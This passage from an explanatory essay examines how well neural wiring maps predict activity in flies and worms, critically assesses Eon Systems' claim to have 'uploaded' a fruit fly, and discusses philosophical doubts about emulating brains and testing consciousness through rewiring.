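Lappalainen and colleagues think their approach worked partly because the fly's visual neurons are sparsely connected. They tested this idea with small artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They built a network, copied only its pattern of connections, and trained the copy on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, activity in the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85 with activity in the original. When 80% existed, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in both cases. A map without connection strengths is therefore most useful where connections are few, and less useful for large cortical areas, which are densely connected in macaques.

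### Where wiring predicts badly

The roundworm should be the easiest animal to predict, because it has the fewest neurons and researchers have mapped it most often. Randi and colleagues tested this by directly measuring how one neuron influences another. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a flash of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and recorded the activity of the others. They got results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

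The anatomy partly predicted these results. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons linked only through other neurons. But a large share of the directly connected pairs showed no measurable influence, and some neurons responded strongly to cells that the anatomy suggested should hardly affect them.

To make a fair comparison, the researchers built a model from the wiring that added up signals along every route through the network. They measured how well it predicted the size of the responses using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement. R² was below 0, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Choosing the strength and sign of each connection to give the best fit improved the predictions, but they remained poor.

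Some of the missing influence travels outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that can't release most neuropeptides normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better, though still not well. In ordinary worms, some of these signals acted in less than a second. Biologists usually think of neuropeptides as slow background influences, so their speed makes it harder to justify leaving them out of a model.

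The measurements also have limits. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and the same stimulation could produce a response on one trial and none on the next. Only 6% of pairs met the strict standard for being counted as connected. Still, the measured influences predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, so they included information missing from the anatomy.

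The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether certain neurons would fire, in circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles. Randi's team asked how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons affect each other, including pairs with no obvious shared function, which is a much harder question. Worms may also depend more on chemical signals outside synapses, and most of their neurons don't seem to fire spikes. Neither set of results justifies a general conclusion that wiring determines activity or that it hardly matters.

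A brain can also be less interdependent than its wiring suggests. Nearly any two neurons in the fly's brain are linked by a short path, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models how activity would flow through those connections and finds that it mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If this is right, much of the fly's brain is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Experiments on living flies still have to confirm it, because the analysis starts from the anatomy, which can be misleading, as it was in the worm.

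### Simulation and emulation

A model can predict an animal's activity or behaviour without working the way its brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a *simulation*, whereas an *emulation* must also reproduce the internal causes. They take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on how whole brain emulation might become possible.

A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains too little information to determine what was going on in her brain.

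Some worm models are simulations in this sense. One project used recordings from 284 worms, but no wiring diagram, to train artificial networks that could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aims for something closer to an emulation that includes the worm's connections, ion channels and muscles. So far it reproduces basic crawling, but not learning or finding food by smell.

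Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on many dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, and whether the model can learn. No existing model scores well on all of them. They also insist that a model's faithfulness depends on how well its predictions match the living animal, and that meeting the minimum requirements for an emulation isn't enough.

Their survey identifies data as the main obstacle. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, but they are usually too slow to capture single spikes. In mice, the largest recordings include about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, because different parameter values can produce the same activity. The survey therefore recommends systematically stimulating neurons, as Randi's team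 did, in animals whose wiring is also known.

Computing power is a smaller problem than it once was. A model of a mouse brain with simple neurons would need about 100 trillion calculations a second, which one modern graphics chip can perform. But it would also need one or two terabytes of memory, and such a chip has less than a third of a terabyte. Researchers have run simplified networks nearly as large as a human brain on large clusters of chips. These simulations show that computers can run networks of that size, but not that the networks work like a human brain, because nobody has a full map of a human brain's connections to build them from.

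### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had copied a fly into a computer. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from only the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a simple rule for when neurons fire. A widely shared video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating.

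Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system works. It combines the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues with an existing virtual body called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints. Philip Shiu is himself a member of Eon's team, as well as a co-author of Zanichelli's survey. The system repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. For example, touching food activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
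2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. Two are for turning, one is for walking forward, and others are for grooming and feeding.
4. Controllers in the virtual body turn these signals into movements for 15 milliseconds. The movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

The controllers produce most of the movement that a viewer notices. The team had already trained them to imitate real flies, so the brain model only has to send something like "forward" or "left", and the controllers coordinate the six legs. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, where circuits control the details of each step. Eon's model doesn't include those circuits.

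Vision has even less effect on the fly's behaviour. The team connected the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues to the brain model, but Eon Systems calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative".

The 91% matches the share of the 164 predictions that Shiu's model got right in 2024, when it had no body, so it doesn't seem to describe the fly in the video. Many of those predictions concerned whether activating a particular neuron would extend the proboscis. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types. Eon's technical explanation gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly's behaviour.

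The company disclosed many of the system's limits. Andregg acknowledged that the team couldn't trace the fly's motor neurons, because the map doesn't include the body, and that the model can't form long-term memories. The technical explanation adds that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that the team chose some of the links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily. It warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. These caveats are sensible but hard to reconcile with the word "uploaded".

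The most damaging criticism is that the video would look much the same without the brain model. A few lines of code could start the grooming controller when dust builds up, start the feeding controller when the fly touches sugar, and otherwise steer towards the food. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, similarly argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already able to walk can make almost any signal, even a random one, look like a fly's behaviour.

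Other virtual flies support this criticism. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies. Realistic movement in a virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that a fly's wiring is producing it.

Eon could answer part of the criticism by running its fly with shuffled connections, as Shiu and colleagues did with the model that had no body. If the shuffled fly failed to groom or feed, that would show that these behaviors depend at least partly on the real wiring, but it wouldn't make the system a faithful emulation. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, researchers should judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. For example, a group of neurons acts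 as a fly's internal compass, and the compass in a good emulation should work the same way.

### Mandelbaum's doubts

Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that even if researchers overcame these problems and emulated a human brain from its wiring, they might still leave out much of the mind. Engineers have to know which details to copy, and he thinks the usual answer, the connections between neurons, is probably wrong. Whole brain emulation therefore requires some understanding of the brain, though it appeals to people partly because it seems to reproduce the mind without that understanding.

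Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from drugs. A sedative can make someone calm and a hallucinogen can change what they see, probably without altering any connections. Hormones such as testosterone also influence behaviour, and some of them come from outside the brain. A functionalist, who thinks the mind depends on functional organisation, could reply that the organisation includes these chemicals. Mandelbaum accepts that this may be the functionalist's best option, but it means giving up the idea that the neuron is the smallest part that matters. If the relevant details extend to molecules, emulation might be impossible in practice.

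Mandelbaum also says that an emulation could be conscious in principle if global workspace theory is right, or if a state is conscious because the brain has a thought about it. If consciousness depends on the particular way brain cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, a computer couldn't have it, however good the copy was. He says nobody has ruled out this biological theory, though he doesn't claim it is true.

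His most unusual argument is that an emulation without feelings might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might have no desires, and some philosophers think that a being without desires can't have beliefs either. A copy with neither would only perform calculations. This argument is less convincing, because an emulation that reproduced everything the brain does would reproduce the processes that make a hungry person walk to the fridge. If it just sat there, it would have failed to copy the brain's function, and that failure would be evident without a theory of feelings.

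His objection from chemistry is much stronger, and the worm experiments support it. But it counts against copying only the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues already expect emulations to need molecular information too.

### Rewiring an emulation

A good emulation would let researchers better test which relations a brain needs. They could start with a fly or a zebrafish and check the emulation against recordings they hadn't used to build it, including recordings of how the animal responds when they silence or stimulate particular neurons. They would then change the relations, first in small ways, such as by swapping the partners of two similar neurons, and later by cutting or redirecting the connections between whole regions. After each change, they would see whether the emulation could still find food, avoid danger, learn and sleep.

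As with the see-saw, a system that fails after any single change might work again after a second. After breaking connections, the researchers would therefore have to let each rewired version adjust its other connections, much as Lappalainen's team trained its models, before deciding that an ability was gone. They would also need to test the versions that kept the ability under unusual conditions, as with the crabs' circuits.

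Such a test could refute a claim about necessity much more easily than it could support one. If one heavily rewired version still learned normally, the original relations would not be necessary for learning. But suppose 10,000 random rewirings all failed. The researchers could be 95% confident that the share p of rewirings that work satisfies

> (1 − p)^10,000 > 0.05, so p < 0.0003.

Even 0.03% of the possible rewirings is an enormous number. If each of the 734 adjustable properties in the fly vision model had only two settings, there would be about 10²²¹ combinations, and 0.03% of those is more than 10²¹⁷. A deliberate search would do better than random changes, but no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

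This test measures only what the emulation can do. A fly can't report its experiences, so nobody could tell whether a rewired fly had lost them. An emulation of a person could talk, but its reports would be no more decisive than those of the people in Chalmers's replacement cases. Computing the perturbational complexity index from a simulated magnetic pulse wouldn't settle the matter either, because researchers have validated the index only on human brains.

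Researchers also need to start with a conscious emulation to find out whether rewiring removes consciousness. Andregg says nobody knows what his company's emulated fly experiences, and the same would be true of a far better emulation. If the original felt nothing, every rewired version could feel nothing too, and comparing them would not show whether rewiring removes consciousness.

Theories of consciousness disagree about what the test could show even if the emulation worked perfectly. According to global workspace theory, the researchers should check whether each rewired version still broadcasts information widely. Under integrated information theory, rewiring the software on an ordinary computer would probably make no relevant difference, so they would have to build each version from physical parts that affect one another as the neurons do. On the biological theory that Mandelbaum describes,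 even these physical versions would be inadequate unless their parts worked enough like living cells.

A theory would have to specify in advance which relations matter, at what level of detail, and what physical properties a machine needs to have them before the test could be a test of consciousness. The theory would also need independent evidence from people, who can say when their experience changes. Researchers can already disturb human brains with drugs, magnetic pulses and electrodes, but they can't yet relate the results to a synapse-level map of the same person's brain.
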